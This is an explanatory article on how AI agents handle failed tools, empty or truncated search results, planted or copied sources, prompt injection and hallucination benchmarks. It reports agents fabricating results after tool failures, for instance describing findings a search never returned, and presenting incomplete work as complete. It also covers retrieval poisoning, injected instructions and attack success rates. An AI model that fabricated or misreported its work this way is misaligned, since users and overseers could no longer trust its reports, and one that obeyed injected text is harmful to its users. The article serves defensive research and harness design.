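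The harness can also use this line, which a simple text search can find. At least 99.7% of the answers that declared FAILED were honest reports. When the model left the line out, it fabricated almost half the time, so its absence is a good reason to withhold the answer.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should decline to act, sets a similar standard. If a necessary tool keeps failing and there is no other way to do the task, the agent should report the failure and say that it can't complete it. An agent that finds a workaround and presents the result as complete fails.

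### Search tools that never come back empty

Software can easily detect a timeout and mark it as an error. A failed search is harder to detect because most search tools return the best-matching passages even when none answers the question. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what agents do when the tool reports that a search has failed. For 557 questions, they removed the passages containing the answers from a Wikipedia index. The tool then returned either its usual passages or a short message saying that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information.

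The table shows how often each agent declined to answer these questions, averaged over two datasets. In one version, the system prompt told the agent to answer "unknown" if it had no supporting evidence. In another, the tool's message suggested trying a different query or answering "unknown".

| Agent | Usual passages | Usual passages, instruction in the system prompt | Message that nothing was found | Message with a suggestion |
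|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | – | 1% | 5% |

For the Qwen models and Haiku, the message from the tool worked much better than the instruction in the system prompt. The message had little effect on Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which answered from memory and were right on 39% of the questions. This may explain why the result differs from Sethi and colleagues', since no model can remember the balance of a fictional account. But a fact checker needs a verdict based on a source, so signalling the failure is not enough for every model, and the two that still answered from memory are much stronger than the others.

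Search-R1 did worst, because it nearly always answered even after the tool returned a refusal, and those answers were nearly always wrong. In 72% of those wrong runs, its reasoning described a finding that the tool had never returned, in one case after four refusals in a row. Its training had rewarded correct answers and given no reward for answering "unknown".

Chandradevan and colleagues knew which questions had no answer in the index because they had removed the passages themselves, but an ordinary search tool would have to estimate this. In their tests with Qwen3-8B, the detector that caught the most failed searches was a language model that judged each passage. It refused 61% of the unanswerable questions in one dataset and 71% in the other, but also 28% and 36% of the answerable ones. Showing the passages with a low-confidence warning barely helped.

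An agent may also judge its results useless but fail to act on that judgement. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents a search tool that had stopped working. After judging five results in a row useless, most agents kept searching, and five of the seven stopped to answer on at most 7% of the questions.

### Invented names and codes

The model writes the query, so it can fabricate details there too. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a simulated aerospace factory. When asked about quality problems at the bonding station, the model, Qwen3-32B, queried the database for a station called "BOND-1", but the station's real code was S4. The database returned no rows. The agent took this to mean that there were no recorded failures and reported that the station's quality was excellent. The bonding station actually had the highest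 rate of defect reports on the line that week.

Chethan then ran 72 questions across six simulated industries. When the model could write any text as the argument, it invented 31 of the 72 codes (43%). The paper's text includes 27 empty results among those 31 queries, but its table lists them as a separate group. When the tool's description listed the allowed codes, the model picked the right one every time. Chethan's system also gives more context for each code, such as which defects can occur at a station, but he acknowledges that the plain list probably accounts for most of the improvement.

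Invented names cause less harm when the system returns an error. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, from a public 2024 dataset. Of 120,801 tool calls, 9,595 (7.9%) were invalid, and 44% of the runs contained at least one invalid call. About 85% of the invalid calls referred to a file, folder, Python module or function that didn't exist. Unlike a missing station in Chethan's database, a missing file produces an error message, so the agent at least learns that something went wrong. Recovery still took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens, and in 30.3% of the episodes that Shan and colleagues traced, the agent never retried the call.

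StateMirror checks the names in a call before the harness runs it. In a test on 100 invalid calls, agents corrected 95 after a warning that named the missing item. A newer run with Qwen3.8 produced 50 warnings in 3,829 actions, or 1.3%. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, although StateMirror missed more than a quarter of the invalid calls in its main evaluation.

A check that a name exists won't catch a real but wrong name. Gurram tested this case by altering arguments after the model had written its call, for example changing London to Manchester. Where the altered call ran without an error, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agents rarely repeated the call with the right value. To catch a wrong name, the harness would have to compare the argument with the user's request.

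Numbers are especially easy to confuse. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive in which documents and scanned pages were numbered separately. All but two of the 17,807 document numbers were also valid numbers for unrelated scans, so an agent that used a document number to fetch a scan got the wrong page without an error. Labelling the numbers hardly helped. When users asked for a scan number that the output did not contain, all 120 answers gave a wrong one without labels, and 113 of 120 did with labels. Jeffries concludes that the software has to enforce the distinction between document and scan numbers.

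### Reading too much into an empty result

An empty result can be good evidence that something doesn't exist. How good depends on *m*, the chance that the search would miss the record if it did exist. By Bayes' rule, and assuming the search never returns a false match, an empty result multiplies the odds of absence by

K = 1 / m

A search that misses one record in 20 has an m of 0.05, so an empty result multiplies the odds by 20. A query for BOND-1 would miss every defect at the bonding station, so its m is 1, K is 1, and the empty result provides no evidence.

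The agent can't estimate m if the tool's output doesn't show how much the tool searched. In Jeffries's archive, one tool read only the first million characters of each text, but its output after a failed search included the words "Searched the FULL text". In one document, the search term first appeared 72 characters past the limit. Jeffries gave outputs like this to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all 120 answers wrongly reported that the term was absent. When the output disclosed the limit, only 9 of 120 answers made this error.

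The original output also included permission to report the term as absent from the transcript, which may partly explain why the models did so. The corrected version added both the disclosure and an instruction not to do this, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The models also had to answer from a single output, whereas a working agent could have searched again.

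Agents make a similar error when a tool returns only part of a list. Another tool in the archive began its output with "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 documents matched and it had fetched only the first 20. With that wording, 62% of the answers in Jeffries's tests contained false claims about the total or the completeness of the list. None did when the output gave the true total. Disclosing the limit outside the output may not be enough. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a study of workplace agents, describes a calendar search that returns at most five events. The tool's description includes this limit, but a model that received five events treated them as the full list.

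A second model that checks the answer against the tool's output will miss the same omissions. Jeffries tested three models on 30 cases in which the output hid a limit, cut off a list or presented an estimate as exact. The models accepted the false answer in all 90 trials when they saw it with this output, and rejected it in all 90 when they saw it with the corrected output.

### Rules for the harness

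Most of these failures have remedies outside the model, and they come down to four rules.

**Only the harness should write observations.** It should stop the model after each action, using function calling or a stop sequence. If a completion contains both an action and a final answer, the harness should run the action and discard the answer. Describing each tool's arguments in the prompt also helps. Gurram's harness initially lacked these descriptions, and when he added them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

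**Every failure has an error status, and every result states its limits.** The software around the tool can turn a blank or redacted field into an error before the model reads it. Sethi and colleagues suggest this as future work, and their results give good reason to expect that it would help. Empty results need different messages depending on what happened, as in these illustrations for the factory:

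| What happened | What the harness could return |
|---|---|
| The station code doesn't exist. | Error: no station BOND-1. Valid codes are S1 to S6. |
| The station exists and has no reports. | Station S4: 0 defect reports from 1 to 7 May. All records searched. |
| The search stopped at a limit. | Station S4: first 20 of 164 reports. The other 144 are not shown. |

**The model has a named way to report failure**, such as the OK/FAILED line or, for a single claim, the "not enough evidence" verdict. The table of refusals suggests putting the instruction in both the system prompt and the tool's message, because models differ in which one they respond to.

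**A program compares the log with the answer.** If the log contains no successful call and the answer states a result, the harness can block the answer without calling another model. Gurram's rule for doing this agreed with a language model's labels about 96% of the time. Comparing individual values is harder. Gurram also tested a simple monitor that blocked any answer containing a number that appeared in no observation. It blocked GPT-4o-mini 62 times, but the model had got only 24% of those tasks wrong when run without the monitor. Some of the mistaken blocks occurred because the monitor counted list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

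The log needs to record what the tool did as well as the text it returned. A log that contains only "Found 20 document(s)" would confirm the false claim that the archive has 20 documents from 1920.

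## What happens when the outside source is wrong or planted?

A model that always follows its observations also follows the false ones. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) describes how, in May 2024, Google's search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. The model had repeated retrieved text from a forum joke and a satirical article. A model that ignored its observations would have avoided both mistakes, but it would also keep giving outdated answers, such as that Argentina has won two World Cups.

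Sources can mislead a checker in several ways:

| Problem | Example | What a checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A university page gives a birthday as 3 July because somebody typed the wrong date. | Find a source that got the date some other way. |
| Outdated page | An article from February 2023 gives Jupiter more moons than Saturn. | Check the date and search for something newer. |
| Copies | Google Scholar lists a paper that doesn't exist because published articles cite it. | Trace the copies to their origin. |
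| Planted falsehood | A network of websites republishes propaganda. | Find out who runs the sites and look for reports from elsewhere. |
| Prompt injection | Text on a page tells any AI agent that reads it to ignore its user. | Treat the text as part of the page and don't act on it. |

Pages written by language models have much the same problem as copies. If a page comes from the model that wrote the draft, or from one trained on similar text, it may contain the same fabrication, and the search then seems to confirm it. Such a page is also more likely to persuade the model. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) states in a formal proposition that models adopt a source's errors more often when the errors match answers they already favoured.

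### Why ten pages can amount to one witness

Suppose a web page answers a yes-or-no question correctly 65% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a page that answers "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.86. Ten such pages with independent errors would multiply the odds by about 490 (1.86¹⁰). But if nine of the pages copied the tenth, they would agree with it whether it was right or wrong, so all ten together would multiply the odds by only 1.86.

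Many real cases fall in between, such as ten newspapers that start from one press release and each do a little reporting. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for this. If the errors of k sources follow normal distributions with the same spread and have a correlation of ρ, the sources are worth

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8, and no number of further sources can bring the total above 2.

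Models don't reliably make this adjustment. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, buildings and organisations, each attributed to an invented source. Most of the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's. The repetition shifted their preferences by 30 percentage points on average. Naming two users above a single table shifted them by only 6 points, so the models were responding much more to the repeated text than to the second user. Telling them to ignore repetition usually wasn't enough to restore the original ranking.

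Some newer models do better when the text explains where each report came from. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested models on scenarios in which messengers pass on observations. With Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed the model's choices by 2.0 points, and adding a second messenger with the same report changed them by 5.7. Switching the second messenger from a shared to a separate observation changed them by 58.7 points, compared with 75.0 for GPT-5.4 and 42.3 for GPT-6 Sol. These models can distinguish a copied report from a separate observation, but web pages seldom state their origins as clearly as these scenarios do.

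A system could instruct the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this with two sources that each gave three reports. Counting a source once was correct when its three reports were exact copies. When the reports had independent errors, all three held useful evidence. In that case, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in all 744 trials, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. The instruction helped Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were copies and hurt it when the errors were independent. A checker therefore has to find out how pages are related before discarding any.

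### Follow the context, trust the model, or weigh both?

Following the outside source works best when it is reliable and the answer can't be in the model's training data, as with a bank balance or yesterday's news. When the model is accurate on the subject and the page is absurd, as with the glue, it is better to trust the model. But a system has to choose before it can tell which case applies.

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of each choice. They took 2,250 questions and claims from three datasets and prepared two contexts for each, the original and one that a language model had altered. The alterations swapped names, shifted dates, introduced contradictions or added distracting evidence.

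They compared ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) with a five-step prompt called Context-Driven Decomposition:

1. State the answer that the context gives.
2. State the answer from memory.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, find the statement responsible and check it against established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and answer.

| Method, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Accuracy, original context | Accuracy, altered context |
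|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 84.9% | 63.0% |
| Five-step prompt | 67.2% | 78.1% |

The prompt raised accuracy by 15.1 points on altered contexts and lowered it by 17.7 on original ones. At these rates, it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of the contexts are false, which would be unusually high for a search engine. A single instruction to override the context when it conflicts with established facts achieved much of the gain, reaching 73.5% accuracy on the altered contexts.

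Even these "false" contexts helped the model, which scored only 44.7% on the same questions without any context. Chen and colleagues think many alterations left other evidence for the right answer in place.

The comparison a model writes to resolve a conflict may not be the real reason for its answer, either. When the researchers inserted a line telling the model to trust the context because no conflict existed, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The same line hardly affected three Claude models, although the five-step prompt had improved their scores by two to five points.

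Pham Van and Tran argue that no fixed policy can be best everywhere. Their benchmark, GRACE, keeps each question the same and changes only its context, a small set of facts from the public database Wikidata. A right answer gains a point, a wrong one loses a point, and an abstention scores zero. If π is the share of contexts that are right, a policy that ignores π has an expected score of

S = π × S(right) + (1 − π) × S(wrong)

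where the two terms on the right are its scores on right and wrong contexts. Per 100 questions, the methods that followed the context with a Qwen model scored 64 to 72 on right contexts and −57 to −74 on wrong ones. Astute RAG, which starts from the model's own knowledge, scored 40 and −8. Take a context-following method that scores 70 and −65. If 90% of contexts are right, it beats Astute RAG by 56.5 to 35.2. If only half are right, it loses by 2.5 to 16. The two are equal when about 66% of contexts are right.

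AdaCAD, a variant of context-aware decoding, gives the context more influence when it changes the model's probabilities more. But a large change shows only that the model and the context disagree. On wrong contexts, AdaCAD's average weight was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). Pham Van and Tran also looked at 267 cases in which a Llama model knew the answer but received a wrong context. The model gave a wrong answer in 19.9% of them with an ordinary prompt, 47.9% with context-aware decoding and 69.7% with AdaCAD.

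Their own system keeps both answers and weighs them. The model writes notes on what it knows in six separate runs, and a small trained network gives each note a confidence, based partly on how many runs produced it. The model then states what the context gives and what its notes give. A classifier estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, and the system adjusts the candidates that came from the context:

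new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the share of right contexts in the classifier's training data, which was 0.25. If the classifier gives the context's answer a probability of 0.40, the formula raises it to 0.95 for a collection in which 90% of contexts are right and lowers it to 0.18 for one in which only 10% are right. The system answers only if some candidate's probability exceeds 0.5.

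With Qwen, this system scored 45.3 on GRACE, and the best competing method scored 29.4. On wrong contexts it scored 17.9, compared with −63.9 for an ordinary prompt. The advantage disappeared as the share of right contexts approached 100%, and also when the model's own answers were often wrong. On questions about housing law, where 60% of those answers were wrong, the system scored 2.0 and an ordinary prompt 11.4. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained altered facts, the Llama version scored −29.1, while a method that ignored the documents and abstained on 62% of the questions scored −9.5.

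In the tests that varied the mix of right and wrong contexts, the system received the true value of π. A real system has to estimate π from labelled examples, and an average over the whole collection can mislead. Someone who plants false pages about one subject lowers π for that subject but barely changes the average.

For a fact checker, weighing both sources seems the best of these policies, as long as the model's memory doesn't overrule a page. The draft came from the model's weights, so letting those weights overrule the page can restore the fabrication that the search was meant to catch. When the two conflict, it is safer to search again and report the disagreement if it remains.

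### Planted falsehoods

Retrieval poisoning means placing false text where a search system will find it. *PoisonedRAG*, which Zou, Geng and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025, studied such attacks on RAG systems. An attack succeeds only if the text appears among the search results and then changes the model's answer.

Chen and colleagues tested the second of these conditions in the worst case. They took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test about popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. For each question, the only retrieved passage was the misconception. Ordinary RAG answered 15.0% of the questions correctly, and the five-step prompt answered 62.0%. They didn't test the model without a passage, so it isn't clear how many questions it would have got wrong anyway. The experiment also doesn't show how often a real search would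 return nothing but a misconception.

The best-known real case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spreads pro-Kremlin claims. According to Meduza (2025), the network only republishes material from Russian state media and similar outlets, so its many pages draw on few original sources. Nukta's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn* reports that NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's falsehoods 33% of the time and that seven cited its articles directly. Some researchers call the network's apparent strategy "LLM grooming", which means trying to influence chatbots by filling the web with text for them to absorb.

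Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute this account. They tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. They also found that 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, and most of those answers described the sites as unverified or disputed. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the failures to data voids, subjects with so little reliable coverage that poor sources dominate the search results.

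The two audits covered different sets of chatbots, and such percentages depend heavily on which questions the testers choose, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. There is less disagreement about the gaps themselves, since in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi also describes how propaganda exploits them. A data void is a problem for a fact checker whatever the publishers intended. A search on an obscure false claim may return ten pages that all support it, because nobody else has written about it. If those pages share an origin, "not enough evidence" is a better verdict than "supported".

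### Why an observation is data and not an instruction

A false page can lead an agent to a wrong answer, but prompt injection can also make it do something its user never asked for. The attack is "indirect" when the attacker's instructions arrive in outside content, such as a web page, an email or a file.

An agent should take instructions from its user and the developer who set it up, not from a web page, however accurate the page may be. If a page includes an instruction for reviewers to mark its claims as supported, a checker can report the instruction. It should also trust the page less, since honest writers have little reason to address the software that checks their pages.

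Models have trouble telling the user's request from instructions planted in a page because both arrive in the same sequence of tokens. The harness labels the page as a tool result, and developers train models to disregard instructions under that label. But the label is only more context, so it makes the model less likely to obey those instructions without ruling it out. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% of attacks hidden in outside content.

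Its successor is much harder to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

The same document includes an external test by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

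Part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5% comes from how each test counts failures. OpenAI averages over single attacks, whereas Gray Swan counts a scenario as a failure if any of the 15 attempts works. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed 3.1% of the time (1 − 0.9979¹⁵), which is still well below 8.5%.

The rest probably comes from the attacks themselves. OpenAI generates its attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained for the purpose. It also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and says that GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to them. It extended this approach for Astra. Gray Swan's attacks came from elsewhere, so they better test whether the resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks. It seems to carry over only partly. Under the same assumption of independence, Gray Swan's results imply a fall from about 2.1% to 0.6% per attempt, a factor of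 3.5 instead of 18.

Gray Swan's figure is therefore the better guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve. Neither number measures the risk of opening an ordinary web page, because most pages contain no attack.

### How much do the defences help?

Looking for independent sources is the best protection against honest errors and copies. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Rahadi to map where documents come from, estimate how many are independent, and give clusters of copies less weight. Searching for exact wording can do some of this with little effort, since a long, unusual phrase on ten pages suggests a common origin. This search will miss reworded copies, and it won't help when every available page comes from the same source.

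Provenance, the record of where a document came from, is useful only if it is genuine. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a claimed source changed how much weight models gave to a message even when nothing confirmed the claim. An attacker can therefore present a planted page as a government report. The harness should label each observation with the address it fetched and keep that label separate from any claims on the page about its source.

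Ranking sources by reliability helps with planted falsehoods, but models may not apply the ranking. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the two records didn't change its choices, while the same swap completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts about each source raised the swap's effect on its choices from 1.0 to 25.6 points, and organising the facts and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.4. The ranking criteria can also mislead. Schuster and colleagues' models favoured accounts with more followers, but followers are easy to fake, and an institution can be wrong where an individual is right.

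None of these measures stops prompt injection, since a reputable site can carry a malicious comment. To guard against it, the agent needs limits on what it may do after reading untrusted text. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that sets out when to pause and ask the user. In simulated workplaces, the policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. It did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These tests used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so they don't measure injection directly. The policy is also only text, which the model may fail to follow, whereas a harness can block a payment.

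A fact checker can work under strict limits because it only has to search, read and return a verdict. If it has no tool for sending email or changing files, an injected instruction can't make it do either. The instruction could still make it return a wrong verdict, or put private text from its context into a search query, which goes to an outside server. The model that reads web pages should therefore have only the claim it is checking in its context, not the user's other documents.

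## How much does web search reduce false claims in current models?

HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026, tests the same models on the same questions with and without web search. Search cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2% and that of GPT-5.2 Thinking from 53.8% to 38.2%. But many of the hallucinations the benchmark counts are not false claims, and other tests of current models give rates from under 1% to 86%.

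### What HalluHard counts

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 questions each for law, research and medicine, and all 200 for programming.

In law, research and medicine, the model has to cite a source wherever it relies on one. A judge, which is a language model with a search tool, extracts the cited claims and checks up to five from each answer, chosen at random:

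1. It searches the web for the cited source, several times if necessary.
2. It checks that the source exists and matches the details in the reference.
3. It opens the full text, including PDFs, and picks out the relevant passages.
4. It decides whether the source supports everything in the claim.

A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, and partial support is a failure. If the model says it can't verify something, that doesn't count against it. Neither does a claim whose source the judge can't open, for example because a website blocks access.

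Reading the full text gives HalluHard's judge an advantage over SAFE, the checker that relies on Google results. One claim cited a physics review on how leptoquarks, a hypothetical kind of particle, affect a rare decay. HalluHard's judge found the discussion in the review, but SAFE had only search snippets and rejected the claim. When two people labelled whether sources supported the claims in ten answers about research, the HalluHard judge's decisions matched their labels 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The comparison covered only about 120 claims, so the gap was roughly seven claims. In a separate check on 100 legal claims, a person agreed with 86% of the judge's decisions about support and 94% of its decisions about references.

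The judge wrongly rejected some claims and wrongly accepted others. It rejected a reference to a real article because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645, and it accepted a legal rule that was broader than anything the court had written. HalluHard measures how often a claim lacks the support its citation is meant to provide, so 30.2% is not the share of false statements. A true claim counts as a hallucination if its reference is faulty, as in the first example, or if the cited source doesn't mention it.

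For programming, the judge instead reads the whole answer, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in it. The judge marks the answer as a hallucination if it contains at least one invented package, wrong installation step or misused function.

### The same models with and without search

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
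|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The averages combine three per-claim rates with one per-answer rate, so they don't measure any single quantity. With programming excluded, search lowered Claude's average from 71.5% to 30.6% and GPT's from 60.9% to 45.7%.

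Search helped most in research and medicine, where the models did worst from memory. With search, Claude's rate of false claims was close to 30% in every subject, so how much it improved depended almost entirely on its rate without search.

In two cases the rate went up slightly, for GPT in law and for Claude in programming. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that search helped. GPT's result in law is especially odd because more reasoning seemed to do what search didn't. At high reasoning effort and without search, its rate fell to 25.7%, well below the 35.6% it reached with search at the default effort. (Low effort gave 28.8%, which was also better than the default, so the benefit of extra reasoning isn't consistent. Claude's rate in law stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every effort level.)

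All the models in the test came out between August and December 2025. Newer models probably make fewer errors, since GPT-5.2 without reasoning or search averaged 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5 under the same conditions. But search may not reduce newer models' errors by the same proportion as it did for the tested models.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

For research questions, the results also show which of the two checks failed. The content column includes nearly all the failed references, because the judge can't count a source as support if it can't identify it. The last column is the overall rate minus the reference failures, leaving the claims that cited a real source correctly but went beyond its contents.

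| Model, research questions | Reference failed | Content failed | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. For GPT, however, the share of all claims that had a correct reference but weren't supported by it barely changed, partly because many more of its claims now had a correct reference. Among claims with a correct reference, the share that the reference didn't support fell from 66% to 49% for GPT and from 74% to 24% for Claude.

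HalluHard attributes much of the remaining problem to PDFs. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the judge could open but the models couldn't open from their search results. A model may therefore know a paper's title and abstract but have to guess the details. Claude cited encyclopedias far more often than GPT, which retrieved more research papers, so Claude may have done better partly because it chose sources it could read.

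Web search makes looking up a model's references a less useful check. On research questions, the lookup would have exposed 46% of Claude's hallucinations and 37% of GPT's without search, but would expose only 24% and 12% with search, even if the lookup made no mistakes. The rest would pass the check because their references are correct.

In the other subjects, too, the models got content wrong far more often than references. In programming, they misused functions more often than they invented packages. This is probably because the names of papers and functions appear all over the web, so models learn them well, while the details may appear only in the full paper or the documentation.

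### Why errors rise in later turns

Hallucination rates in law, research and medicine rose as the conversation went on. Any false claims the model made earlier remain in its context and make related false claims more probable.

To test this, the researchers counted how many incorrect references from the first answer reappeared later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166, or 20%, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, or 4%. The other five models repeated between 3.7% and 12.5%. Repeated references therefore explain only part of the rise, though an early mistake can also lead to new ones without being repeated.

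The follow-up questions may also be responsible. In law, the simulated user has instructions to ask questions that are "specific and focused on legal precedents", which could push the model towards more obscure cases with each turn. In programming, where the rate fell over the conversation, the follow-ups made the task easier. A conversation might begin with a request for a whole program and end with a question about one slow query, which gives the model fewer opportunities to make things up.

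Whatever the cause, it makes sense to check the first answer before asking the next question, because correcting a false citation at the end doesn't fix the answers the model has already built on it.

### Why easy questions give a better impression

Search looks much more effective on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one agreed answer each, where models with a search tool score close to perfect. Answer length can't explain the difference, because HalluHard's rates in law, research and medicine are also calculated per claim.

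SimpleQA and HalluHard test different kinds of claims. Each SimpleQA question has a known answer, and often a single sentence on a web page contains it. The model needs to find that sentence and copy a name or a date. In HalluHard, the model chooses what to claim. It may describe how a court reasoned or what a trial found in one group of patients, and a search snippet seldom contains that much detail.

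SimpleQA also has an easier standard than HalluHard, which requires a claim to be in the source that the model cites. SimpleQA's grader compares the answer with a key, so a model still scores a point if it gets the right date from memory or from a page that doesn't establish it.

Obscurity also affects how often models make false claims. A smaller HalluHard experiment used 350 short questions about artworks by little-known artists, papers with fewer than 50 citations, and artworks and papers that the researchers had made up. The models were more likely to decline to answer when the subject was made up, and more likely to give a false answer when it was real but obscure. The researchers suspect that obscure subjects appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess. A search can fix this if some page states the fact plainly, as it does for a SimpleQA question, but it is less useful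 if the fact is in a PDF that the model can't open.

### What is a hallucination rate a percentage of?

Benchmarks calculate hallucination rates over different units, such as claims or responses. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking, as AIGazine reports them, include both. On prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

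These two rates are roughly consistent. If each claim has an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, an answer with seven claims contains an error 5.5% of the time (1 − 0.992⁷). Real answers often make more than seven claims, which would raise that figure, but their errors tend to cluster and the per-response rate counts only major ones, which would lower it. The size of the improvement also depends on which rate is used. GPT-5.1 Thinking had error rates of 1.5% per claim and 8.8% per response, so the newer model reduced errors by 47% per claim but by 34% per response.

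HalluHard's results look worse when counted by answer rather than by claim. If 30% of claims fail and the failures are independent, only 17% of five-claim answers would have no failed claims (0.7⁵). If failures cluster in some answers, that figure would be higher, but probably still too low for a reader to trust a whole answer without checking it.

AA-Omniscience divides by something else again. It asks 6,000 expert-level questions on subjects such as business, law, health and engineering, and the models have no search tool. Its hallucination rate is

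wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

This formula excludes fully correct answers and measures only what a model does when it fails to get the answer right, so a model can score well by declining to answer. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 didn't get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions (0.86 × 43).

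Search could raise the hallucination rate while making the model much more accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that GPT-5.5 with a search tool answered 90 of 100 questions correctly, got nine wrong and declined one. Its wrong answers would have fallen from 37 to nine, but its hallucination rate would have risen from 86% to 90%, because the rate covers only the questions it didn't get right, and it answered nine of those ten incorrectly.

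| Test | What counts as an error | Divided by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluHard, except programming | A claim that its citation doesn't support, or a faulty reference | Cited claims in the sample | 30.6%, Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
| HalluHard, programming | An answer with an invented package, wrong installation step or misused function | All answers | 29.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
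| OpenAI, by claim | An incorrect claim | All claims | 0.8%, GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| OpenAI, by response | A response with a major error | All responses | 5.8%, GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| AA-Omniscience | A wrong answer | Questions not answered fully correctly | 86%, GPT-5.5 without search |

These percentages can't be compared with one another, so the table is not evidence that GPT-5.5 makes a hundred times as many false claims as GPT-5.2.

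### Developers' own figures

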